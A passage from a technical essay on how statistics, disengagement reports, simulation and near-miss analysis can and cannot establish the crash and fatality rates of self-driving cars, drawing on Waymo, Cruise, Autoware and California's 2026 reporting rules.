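The chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore only 50%, and the observer can be 95% confident of only t₀/19 hours. By this rule, a fleet that had driven 270 million miles without causing a death would have a 95% chance of driving only another 14 million without causing one, or about three and a half weeks of Waymo's driving. Anyone who wants more confidence than that must have good grounds for it before the test. A development method's track record is rarely enough. After ten successes in ten projects, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project a 92% chance of success.

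### Updating a belief about a failure rate

In Bayesian inference, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the observed record at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to 100% (the posterior).

Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 crashes per million miles, or ordinary, with 3.3, the same as the average American driver. A good car has a 61% chance of driving a million miles without a crash, and an ordinary one has a 3.7% chance. If the car does so, an assessor who initially thought the two equally likely should be 0.61/(0.61 + 0.037) = 94% sure that it is good. An assessor who started with different odds would get a different answer.

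| Belief that the car is good, before the test | After a million miles with no crash | After a million miles with one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 22% |
| 50% | 94% | 71% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

In practice, an assessor has to spread the prior over every possible failure rate, not just two. When few failures have been observed, the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape, which nobody can justify in detail.

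### Taking the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) use only three numbers: a safety goal ε, the assessor's confidence θ that the car already meets it, and a lower limit on any car's failure rate. Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car, so the result doesn't overstate that confidence, whichever of them is right.

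For a record without failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. The share θ sits exactly at the goal, the highest rate that still meets it. The rest sits just above p, the rate the developer wants to rule out, because among the unacceptable rates this is the one most likely to produce a clean record. To reach a posterior confidence c, the car must drive

n = ln[ (c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ) ] / (p − ε)

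miles without a failure. Zhao and colleagues take RAND's human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as p and set the goal a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

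By the same formula, the two methods require the same number of miles when the assessor starts about 49% confident, and someone who starts at 95% needs no miles. The saving of 206 million miles therefore comes entirely from being 90% sure, before any public driving, that the car is a hundred times safer than a human. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such confidence on simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify beliefs as strong as self-driving cars require.

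The method requires a very large number of miles once the record includes deaths. For a record with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 78.9 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, a death rate no more than 80% of the human one. They describe this as 10 to 20 times more than other methods require. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts from a flat prior, which gives 6.4 billion miles, about a twelfth as many. RAND's corresponding figure of 5 billion supports only the weaker claim that the car's rate is below the human one.

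The distance is so long because deaths change the worst prior. It now puts 90% of the probability at the floor, one death per 10^15 miles, where 43 deaths are practically impossible. The other 10% remains just above the rate to be ruled out. Because the prior puts nothing in between, the deaths count overwhelmingly against the floor even if the car's true rate lies in that gap, and it takes an enormous distance to make the higher rate look even less likely. The floor is a guess about such things as tires failing on a highway. Raising it to one death per 10^12 miles would reduce the required distance from 78.9 billion miles to about 45 billion.

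Under conservative Bayesian inference, a developer that had shown parity with human drivers after 69 million miles without a death would need about 1.5 billion more to show it again after a single death. The classical method would require about 435 million in total. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful early on, before any failures. Once a fleet has matured, it has enough failures for ordinary statistics.

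### Extending a clean record in steps

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. They call this distance the confidence horizon. A company deciding whether to run its fleet for another year can use it instead of proving a lifetime failure rate.

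The assessor supplies one number, the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the mishap in question. If it does have such a fault, the method again assumes the worst possible failure rate. That rate is neither very high nor very low, because a very high rate would already have caused a mishap and a very low one wouldn't cause one within the horizon. The horizon is then a fixed multiple of the distance driven so far without a mishap.

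| Horizon, as a multiple of past driving | Prior belief needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In one example, the assessor starts with 80% confidence and accepts a 10% risk of a mishap, which gives a multiple of three. If one car drives for a month without a mishap, three cars can drive for the next month and, if that also passes without a mishap, nine for the month after. After three months without a mishap, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which justifies another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. With a multiple of five, a year without a mishap justifies five more years for a fleet of constant size but only about a year and a half for one that grows at a steady rate.

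A single mishap destroys all the confidence built up this way. That is reasonable for a truck in a mine, or for the first months of a robotaxi service, but a large fleet will eventually have mishaps even if it is acceptably safe. Driving software based on machine learning is also unlikely to be free of faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest assuming a very low failure rate instead of zero, which works if the horizon is short. Their calculation also requires the car and the way it is used to stay the same.

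### The objection that every update resets the count

Robotaxi companies don't meet that last condition. In a December 2025 discussion of the RAND study on the System Safety mailing list, a forum for safety engineers, Koopman (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) wrote that every software update, perhaps weekly, "potentially invalidates previous experience", and that every change in the operating environment does too. Chambers (2025) went further in the same thread, writing that changing one line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) had made the same point about changes to the code in *Certified Control*.

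The objection is sound because a small change to software can have a large effect, whereas a slightly thicker beam is only slightly stronger. Chambers cites an outage in 2019, when one bad firewall rule at the internet company Cloudflare took down a large part of the web. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that running the software for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. A record of steady improvement doesn't solve this, because the latest release may break the trend.

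Discarding all earlier evidence after a software change would cause only a short delay, at least for common crashes. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every week and counted no miles from earlier releases. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would need the following times to show with 95% confidence that a release with no failures was better than human drivers. The human rate for fatal crashes is the national one for surface streets, and the other human rates are Waymo's benchmarks.

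| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected for human drivers in a week | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 15 | 1.4 days |
| Serious-injury-or-worse crash | 0.21 | 0.8 | 3.6 weeks |
| Fatal crash | 0.018 | 0.07 | 42 weeks |

In practice, a release with Waymo's average rate would have about three injury crashes in a week, and human drivers would have that few only 0.02% of the time. So a week is enough to show that a release causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even if all earlier miles are ignored. But a strict reset would rule out any claim about deaths, because no release would be on the road long enough to support one.

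### Waymo's case for pooling releases

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers. It argues that splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that road safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine several manufacturers' systems. Waymo assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing it against acceptance criteria and maintaining a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

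This is a good defense of the pooled figure as history, because an average over many releases is still a valid record of how many crashes the fleet has had. Using it to predict how the next release will perform requires a further assumption. Strigini (2025) drew the same distinction on the mailing list. Accident statistics show that most large airliners have been safe, but a regulator has to decide whether a new type will be one of the exceptions. Pooled studies of emergency braking also don't show that the next manufacturer's brakes will work.

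Waymo's data can partially test that assumption. The fleet had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million miles. The pooled rate through June 2026 is 0.29, which implies about 45 such crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. The drop is too large to be chance, and the human benchmark hardly changed, so easier streets probably don't explain it. On this measure the software seems to have improved, and pooling makes the later releases look worse than they were.

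However, an improving average can hide a bad release. Suppose one weekly release doubled the rate of injury crashes. There would be about five that week instead of about three, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference only 29% of the time. The pooled total of about 180 injury crashes would barely change.

Like a development method's record, the record of earlier releases is some evidence about the next one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after 50 releases with no deterioration, the chance that the next one is worse is 1 in 52. At one release a week, that is about one bad release a year, and the formula doesn't estimate how bad it would be.

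Moving to a new city raises a similar question. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmarks for its cities differ more than threefold. Experience in one city has therefore been a fair guide to the crash rate in another, but a poor guide to the improvement over human drivers. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to Los Angeles would predict 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, less than a third of the actual rate. None of these cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't show how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

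### When old miles can count

According to Bishop and colleagues, developers can reuse old evidence if they can show convincingly that the change has not made the car less safe. Old miles can then count as if the new version had driven them, and any error will be on the side of caution. But nobody can be certain that this condition holds.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) builds that doubt into conservative Bayesian inference. In its example, a car has driven through a city's winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. Adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios (short stretches of driving) without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones, a ratio of roughly eight to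 one. The ratio gets worse as winter evidence accumulates, because more winter driving cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is safer.

They leave software updates to future work, and updates are the harder case. Weather records can show that summer is milder than winter, but there is no comparable measure of whether a new neural network is safer than the old one. A developer can rerun recorded situations through the new version and run the old and new versions side by side in the same cities. But a side-by-side trial is slow if it relies on injury crashes. With Waymo's whole fleet split evenly between two versions, it would take about 14 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury-crash rate. A quicker check would have to count events that happen more often, such as minor contacts or hard braking, and would need evidence that those events predict injuries.

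They also need detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to over-optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be conservative. An update might lower total errors by reducing needless braking, even though the car misses more real hazards. Waymo publishes its mileage by place but not by software release, so outsiders cannot use it to check for this.

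Recent work on safety cases treats software updates as routine. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of the British developer Wayve's system, calls for an analysis of how each update affects safety. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) says that the safety argument must stay valid while cars are on the road, and that developers should revise it when field data reveal a problem. These procedures identify which evidence an update has weakened, but they don't determine how many of the miles driven before the update still count.

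Jackson and colleagues would avoid the question by keeping the part that matters for safety small and fixed. In their design, the main software proposes an action and attaches sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. To continue straight ahead, for example, it submits laser measurements dense enough to show that no sizable obstacle is in the way. A simple monitor checks the evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. Engineers can prove mathematically that the monitor's checks are correct, and the proof still holds after any update to the main software. Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale, with laser-based obstacle detection on a race car.

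Leaving the monitor unchanged still doesn't guarantee that the crash rate will stay the same. As Zhao and colleagues point out, updating the main software changes the mistakes that a backup system has to catch. A monitor that stopped nearly every dangerous action by the old version might stop a smaller share of the new version's.

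## What disengagement counts can and cannot show

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the system or the system hands back control. Of the events that happen more often than crashes, disengagements have the longest public record. For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report them every year. It dropped the requirement in 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that other measures were more informative about safety.

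### What California counted

Under the old rule in the California Code of Regulations, a disengagement occurred in a car with a test driver when the system detected a failure of its own technology, or when safe operation required the driver to take control immediately. Companies reported the date, place and cause of each disengagement, and the miles each car had driven autonomously. The disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by those miles.

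Each company decided which takeovers met the definition. If a test driver braked for a cyclist whom the software might have seen a moment later, someone at the company had to judge whether safety had required the takeover. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 change says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's own wording is much narrower.

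Disengagement counts left out much of the companies' driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as systems below Level 3 and cars operating under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. The release also says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, although people often used them that way.

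For 2019, Waymo reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles over 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200 miles. Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, reported 0.082 per 1,000 miles over 831,040 miles, or one every 12,200 miles. Both rates equal 4.1 nines. If every disengagement were a crash, Waymo's cars would have crashed 23 times as often as the average American driver.

Researchers use the measure despite this problem because it produces much more data than crashes do. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) studied the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Waymo had 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 13% if they occurred independently. Average human drivers would have been in about nine police-reported crashes over that distance, enough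 to measure their crash rate only to within about 65%. Hong and colleagues add that responsibility for a collision can be hard to determine.

### From a disengagement to a crash

To convert disengagements into a crash rate, we need to know how many takeovers prevented a crash and how severe those crashes would have been. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimated both for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, nearly all in 2019 with a test driver aboard.

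For each takeover, Schwall and colleagues simulated what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened, using the software version it was running that day. They then checked whether its simulated path overlapped anyone else's recorded path. An overlap didn't necessarily mean a crash, because the other road user might have reacted differently. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver overrides it and keeps going. The car behind never had to brake, so replaying its recorded path would send it into the back of the slowing Waymo. In such cases they replaced the recorded path with a model of how a human would brake or swerve. If the simulation still produced a contact, they estimated its severity from the impact speed and angle.

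There were 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 (62%) were simulated. The test drivers prevented slightly fewer than 29, because two of the contacts counted as simulated were real ones that followed a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it. That leaves 27 prevented contacts, or 57% of the total. Many of the 47 were trivial, and in one of the real ones a pedestrian or cyclist bumped into a stationary Waymo at low speed. Eight, five of them simulated, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

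Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, 27 in all, led to simulated contact, so there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. That is at least 58 times the rate Waymo reported in California for the same year. The cities differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition of a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues counted every exit from automated driving, and they note that California's definition was narrower.

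| Event counted, Waymo, mainly 2019 | Miles per event | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement, Phoenix | 226 or fewer | 2.4 or fewer |
| Reported disengagement, California | 13,200 | 4.1 |
| Real or simulated contact, Phoenix | 130,000 | 5.1 |
| Real or simulated contact with an airbag deployment, Phoenix | 760,000 | 5.9 |

The last two rows estimate how the 2019 software would have performed without test drivers. The estimated rate of 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles is close to the 1.6 in Waymo's current human benchmark, which covers different years and a wider set of cities. The estimate is based on only eight events, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6, and the software might have been much better than human drivers or considerably worse.

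The estimate also depends on Waymo's model of human reactions, which gives a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. If a following driver reacted half a second later, a near miss could become a collision. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that later models may produce different outcomes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using such simulated results to compare the cars' collision rates with human benchmarks before a release. It adds that neither simulation nor real driving is enough on its own.

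A disengagement can also create danger. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes an October 2021 crash of a Pony.ai test car. A diagnostic check mistook a tiny rounding discrepancy for an error in the car's location and shut the driving system down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. A simple count treats that shutdown the same as a test driver's needless tap on the brake.

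### Fitting a trend

Reliability growth models extrapolate the improvement from fixing faults, as Butler and Finelli did for their experimental programs. For a car, this means fitting a curve to the distances between past failures and using it to predict the distance to the next one.

Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to Waymo's California reports, which recorded 528 disengagements over 51 months. The models required as input the distance between disengagements, but the reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results. After each disengagement, every model predicted the median distance to the next.

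The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too high or too low. Zhao and colleagues found this by comparing each model's predictions with what happened next. For example, if a model is well calibrated, half of the actual distances should be shorter than the predicted median. They used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, and most of the models then gave a median of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at random, that corresponds to an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, not far from the 12,100 in the data used by Hong and colleagues.

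These models are useful for planning next month's tests. Predicting when a car will reach six nines is much harder, because the answer depends on which curve one chooses. One of the models that Hong and colleagues use, named after Musa and Okumoto, gives the disengagement rate at time t as

λ(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t),

where θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ determines how quickly it falls. After a long time the rate is roughly 1/(θ₁t), so each additional nine requires ten times as much total testing time as the last. If a company reached four nines after two years, it would reach five after about 20 years and six after about 200. Under the Gompertz model, which they also use, the rate eventually falls by a constant percentage each month, so every nine takes the same time. Karpathy's "march of nines" resembles the second curve if a constant amount of work takes a constant amount of time. Over two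 years of data, the two curves can look very similar.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalyzed the same two years with a simpler model in which the rate changes by a fixed percentage each month. The last column below extends their trends to show how long each company would take to gain a nine.

| Company | Miles per disengagement | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval | Months per nine |
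|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12,100 | −2% | −5% to +1% | 110 |
| Cruise | 8,300 | −7% | −9% to −5% | 32 |
| Pony.ai | 4,400 | −14% | −20% to −6% | 16 |
| Zoox | 1,700 | +1% | −4% to +5% | no improvement |

The interval for the trend in Waymo's disengagements includes zero, so Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor it rather than claiming progress. A standard Poisson calculation would have made the decline look almost statistically significant, but Waymo's monthly counts varied twice as much as that model assumes. The extra variation could come from clusters of related failures, or from changes in the fleet or its routes.

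If Cruise's disengagement rate had continued its trend from 2019, it would have reached one per million miles by about mid-2024. By then Cruise had lost its permit to run driverless cars in California. According to the State Assembly, in October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash. A disengagement trend could not have predicted these events, since a car with no test driver has nobody aboard to take over.

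Using such a trend to predict when cars will reach six nines for *crashes* also requires assuming that the share of disengagements that would have ended in a crash stays constant, which it probably doesn't. If engineers fix the routine problems first, the remaining disengagements will be fewer but more dangerous on average, and the crash rate will fall more slowly than the disengagement count.

### Incentives, definitions and cautious drivers

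Zhao and colleagues warn that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety can be dangerous, because it rewards companies for lowering the rate, even if the risk stays the same. A company could lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by moving its hardest tests to another state, where California didn't count them. It could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would improve the published figure but make the testing more dangerous.

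Cautious test drivers inflate the count. Two companies with identical software would report different rates if only one trained its drivers to take over at the first doubt. The rate also depends on the roads. Hong and colleagues note that Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, which may explain part of its high rate.

The count also leaves out dangerous behavior that the test driver doesn't notice, as Pan and colleagues point out. According to Zhao and colleagues, this problem could get worse as the software improves, because drivers who trust it pay less attention and become less able to intervene. A falling disengagement rate could then reflect better software, less attentive drivers or both.

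Defenders of the measure can reply that a company's own record still shows whether it is improving, because if the company always reports the same fraction of its takeovers, that fraction cancels out when we compare years. Cruise's rate fell from 0.19 per 1,000 miles in the first year of the two-year period to 0.082 in the second, a drop much too large to be chance. The drop is reasonable evidence that something improved, and a manager at Cruise, who would know whether the routes or the drivers' instructions had changed, could learn more from it than an outsider.

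Waymo's record shows how easily the fraction or the roads might change. Its disengagement rate barely moved over those two years, yet by late 2020 the company was expanding its driverless service in Phoenix. Perhaps the software improved while the test routes got harder, or perhaps the improvement came in Arizona, outside California's count. The published series isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A sudden rise on unchanged routes deserves investigation, but without the company's internal records, a fall or a flat rate is little evidence of whether the software improved.

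### What replaced the reports in 2026

The last annual disengagement reports covered December 2024 to November 2025, when companies drove more than nine million test miles in California. By then, the reports left out most of the driving that mattered to the public, because Waymo's paid service ran under a deployment permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on April 28, 2026. In its statement of reasons, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and that, of the measures the DMV had considered, they have the weakest link to safety.

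California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the new reports for companies that are testing. They must report their autonomous miles every month, along with three kinds of event:

- **System failures**, when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations**, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it.
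- **Hard braking**, when a car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), braking at more than half the force of gravity for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 or higher.

These requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were announced. The rules close the largest gap in the old reports because, according to the State Assembly's summary, commercial services must also report their mileage, system failures and immobilizations, but not hard braking.

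The hard-braking measure is the clearest improvement because it uses sensor readings to determine what counts. It still needs interpretation, since a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. But unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision, and these made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. Federal regulators investigated Cruise's braking in 2023 and closed the case after the company recalled its software.

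Counts of immobilizations measure a different kind of reliability. When a power cut in December 2025 knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights, Waymo's cars stopped in the road. A stalled car can block a fire engine even if it injures nobody, so the reports must state how long the car was stopped and whether it obstructed emergency services.

The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. Companies must report every system failure, regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened. But the rule may not cover takeovers in which the software made a poor decision and nothing malfunctioned. Four of the simulated contacts in Phoenix came from cases where the test driver took over after a Waymo slowed for a right turn and another driver tried to pass it on the right. A company might reasonably leave out such cases if no component had failed, although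 they reveal more about crash risk than a faulty sensor that brings the car to a safe stop.

### Interventions by Tesla owners and safety monitors

Neither the old nor the new rules cover Full Self-Driving as private Tesla owners use it, because it is a Level 2 system. Some owners log when they had to intervene and pool their logs online. These logs have the same problems as the California reports, and a few more. The owners are volunteers, and they decide which interventions were critical. They can also switch the system off before a junction they know it handles badly, so any intervention they avoid this way is missing from the log.

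A single owner's experience can support only a weak claim. Someone who drives the American average of 13,600 miles in a year without a critical intervention can be 95% confident only that the rate of critical interventions is below one in about 4,500 miles, which is 3.7 nines. Even this bound assumes that every mile was representative and the software never changed.

Pooling thousands of owners' logs gives a more precise intervention rate, but it doesn't show how many of those interventions prevented a crash. Suppose the logs showed one critical intervention every 2,000 miles. If every intervention had prevented a crash, the software alone would have 3.3 nines. If only one in 1,000 had prevented a crash, it would have 6.3 nines. In the first case, the software would crash about 150 times as often as the average driver, and in the second, less than a sixth as often.

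Owners' logs are better suited to comparing software versions. If the same owners drove the same routes and recorded 100 critical interventions with one version and 50 over the same distance with the next, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But owners could also record fewer interventions because they have grown more trusting or expect the new version to be better.

Safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis could provide stronger evidence, because they work under set instructions and don't choose when to use the system. To estimate a crash rate from their interventions, Tesla would have to publish each intervention with its mileage and software version, and simulate what would have happened without it, as Schwall and colleagues did for Waymo. Outsiders would also need to know about remote staff who can stop or redirect the car, because a car with no monitor in the seat may still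 get human help.

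## Simulation, near misses and reconstructed crashes as evidence

Fatal crashes happen too rarely for their rate to be measured directly, and disengagements are common but only loosely connected to crashes. Developers and researchers therefore simulate traffic in which danger is common, extrapolate from near misses and minor crashes, replay old fatal crashes with the new software driving, or prove that a car follows safe rules. Each method avoids billions of miles of road testing by relying on an assumption that needs its own evidence.

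### Making danger common

Crashes are as rare in a simulator that copies ordinary traffic as they are on the road. A car with exactly six nines would need 100 million simulated miles to have 100 crashes. Importance sampling, a statistical method, makes dangerous events more frequent and then corrects the crash count for the increase.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and the car under test crashes in one of every ten such cases, or once in a million miles. A tester now changes the simulator so that cut-ins happen once every ten miles, which is 10,000 times as often. In 10,000 simulated miles there are about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Because the tester made each crash 10,000 times more likely, each counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash, and the estimated rate is

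100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 miles = 1 crash per million miles.

This is the right answer, and about as precise as 100 million ordinary miles would give. In general, if P is the natural distribution of traffic and q the altered one, the crash probability over n simulated drives is approximately

(1/n) × Σ c(x) × P(x)/q(x),

where c(x) is 1 if drive x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

The method works well only if the tester knows which events are dangerous. Suppose the car has another weakness that also causes one crash per million miles, and the tester leaves it at its natural frequency. A 10,000-mile run then has about a 1% chance of including such a crash. The estimates average out to the true rate over many runs, but about 99 runs in 100 give roughly half that rate, and the other gives more than 50 times that rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes one remedy,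 which is to find the most likely scenario in each dangerous region and sample around all of them, though this still misses any region the search doesn't find.

Heavy traffic also makes estimation harder, because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every altered move. If all the vehicles behave abnormally all the time, the weights vary enormously and a few drives dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that it is enough for one of the other vehicles to make a hostile move at selected moments, with all of them driving normally otherwise.

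In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose those moments. On a simulated two-lane highway, this raised the car's crash rate from 1.6 in every ten million 400-meter drives in natural traffic to 3.2 in every 1,000. After weighting, the two rates agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 drives (about 23,000 miles) instead of 190 million (47 million miles), a speed-up of 2,100 times.

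Crashes became 20,000 times as frequent, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of what that increase might suggest, because the crashes had unequal weights. I calculate from those figures that about 290 weighted crashes were needed to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones.

The largest speed-ups, more than 100,000 times, came from test tracks, where a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars. At Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, 117 tests gave the same precision as an estimated 21 million tests in natural traffic would.

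Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same result as their simulation of natural traffic. This does not show that the simulation resembles a real road. They varied the road layout and the behavior of other vehicles but not, for example, the weather.

### The curse of rarity

Traffic is hardest to simulate accurately in the dangerous situations that matter for safety. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare, and can arise in so many ways, that most driving data contain almost no information about them. They define rarity as −log10 of the share of samples that contain a critical event, the same logarithm that converts a failure rate into a number of nines. Under simplifying assumptions, a network that learns from all the data has a training signal with at least 10^r times the variance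 of one that learns only from critical events, where r is the rarity. At a rarity of six, the variance is at least a million times as large.

The problem gets worse as cars improve, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from. It also affects a simulator's models of human drivers and pedestrians. A small error in how a simulated pedestrian steps off the curb can make the car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

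*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turns this line of work into a two-part test that an outside body could run. The first part resembles a driving test, with 14 scenarios such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The difficulty of each case depends on how hard the car must brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake in similar situations. A newer version of Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. In the scenario where an oncoming car drifts into its lane, Autoware crashed in all 51 cases.

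In the other part, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity in accelerated traffic. It crashed an estimated once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. For example, when a car edged into a roundabout, Autoware replanned its path and then froze, a bug that its developers later fixed.

The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match doesn't independently confirm the traffic model's accuracy, because Liu and colleagues had used the same crash records to set how often simulated drivers overlook things. They also gave Autoware the true positions of nearby objects, so the test excluded perception errors. Measuring Autoware's crash rate doesn't need acceleration, because the rate is so high that an ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes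 in about 10,000 miles. Accelerated simulation is mainly useful for cars that crash about as rarely as humans do, or less often.

Autoware's results also differ greatly between the two studies. The 21 million tests in the 2023 estimate imply about 1.4 crashes per million tests at Mcity. Even if each test covered only a few hundred meters, the crash rate in 2025 was several hundred times higher. The software and the traffic model had both changed, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a crash rate for Autoware in general.

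Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicts the crash rate of one version of the driving software, but the next version very occasionally makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, the simulator misses the crash. This is a serious objection to approving a software update by simulation alone, but it is weaker when a developer regularly checks the simulator's predictions against real-world driving results.

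### From near misses to crashes

Near misses on real roads involve real drivers, so counting them doesn't require simulating anyone. However, it is hard to estimate the number of crashes from the number of near misses. Time to collision is a common measure of how close a near miss was. It is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or course, and it reaches zero in a crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the lowest time to collision during a simulated drive as its measure of safety.

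Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the large events in a sample to larger ones that the sample may not contain. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. For many kinds of data, the amounts by which events pass a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. If a near miss is any event with a time to collision below one second, the probability that it falls at least x seconds further below is

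(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A crash corresponds to x = 1. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ).

Suppose a car has one near miss every 1,000 miles and σ is 0.145 seconds. If ξ is 0, one near miss in 1,000 is a crash, so the car crashes once every million miles. If only ξ changes, the car crashes once every 190,000 miles at ξ = 0.1 and once every 120 million miles at ξ = −0.1.

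The hundred near misses in 100,000 miles of driving would determine ξ only to within about 0.2 either way, which would leave the crash rate almost unknown. A fleet that drove 4 million miles a week would have 4,000 near misses each week, enough to determine ξ to within about 0.03 and the crash rate to within roughly a factor of two, if σ were known.

However much data is collected, estimating crash rates from near misses relies on the assumption that crashes are extreme cases of the same process. That is plausible for a car that tends to brake slightly late, because it will have many near misses for every crash. It is much less plausible for a fault like Autoware's roundabout bug, which appeared only when two cars were in particular positions. Such a fault could cause a crash before causing any near misses.

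### Do minor crashes predict fatal ones?

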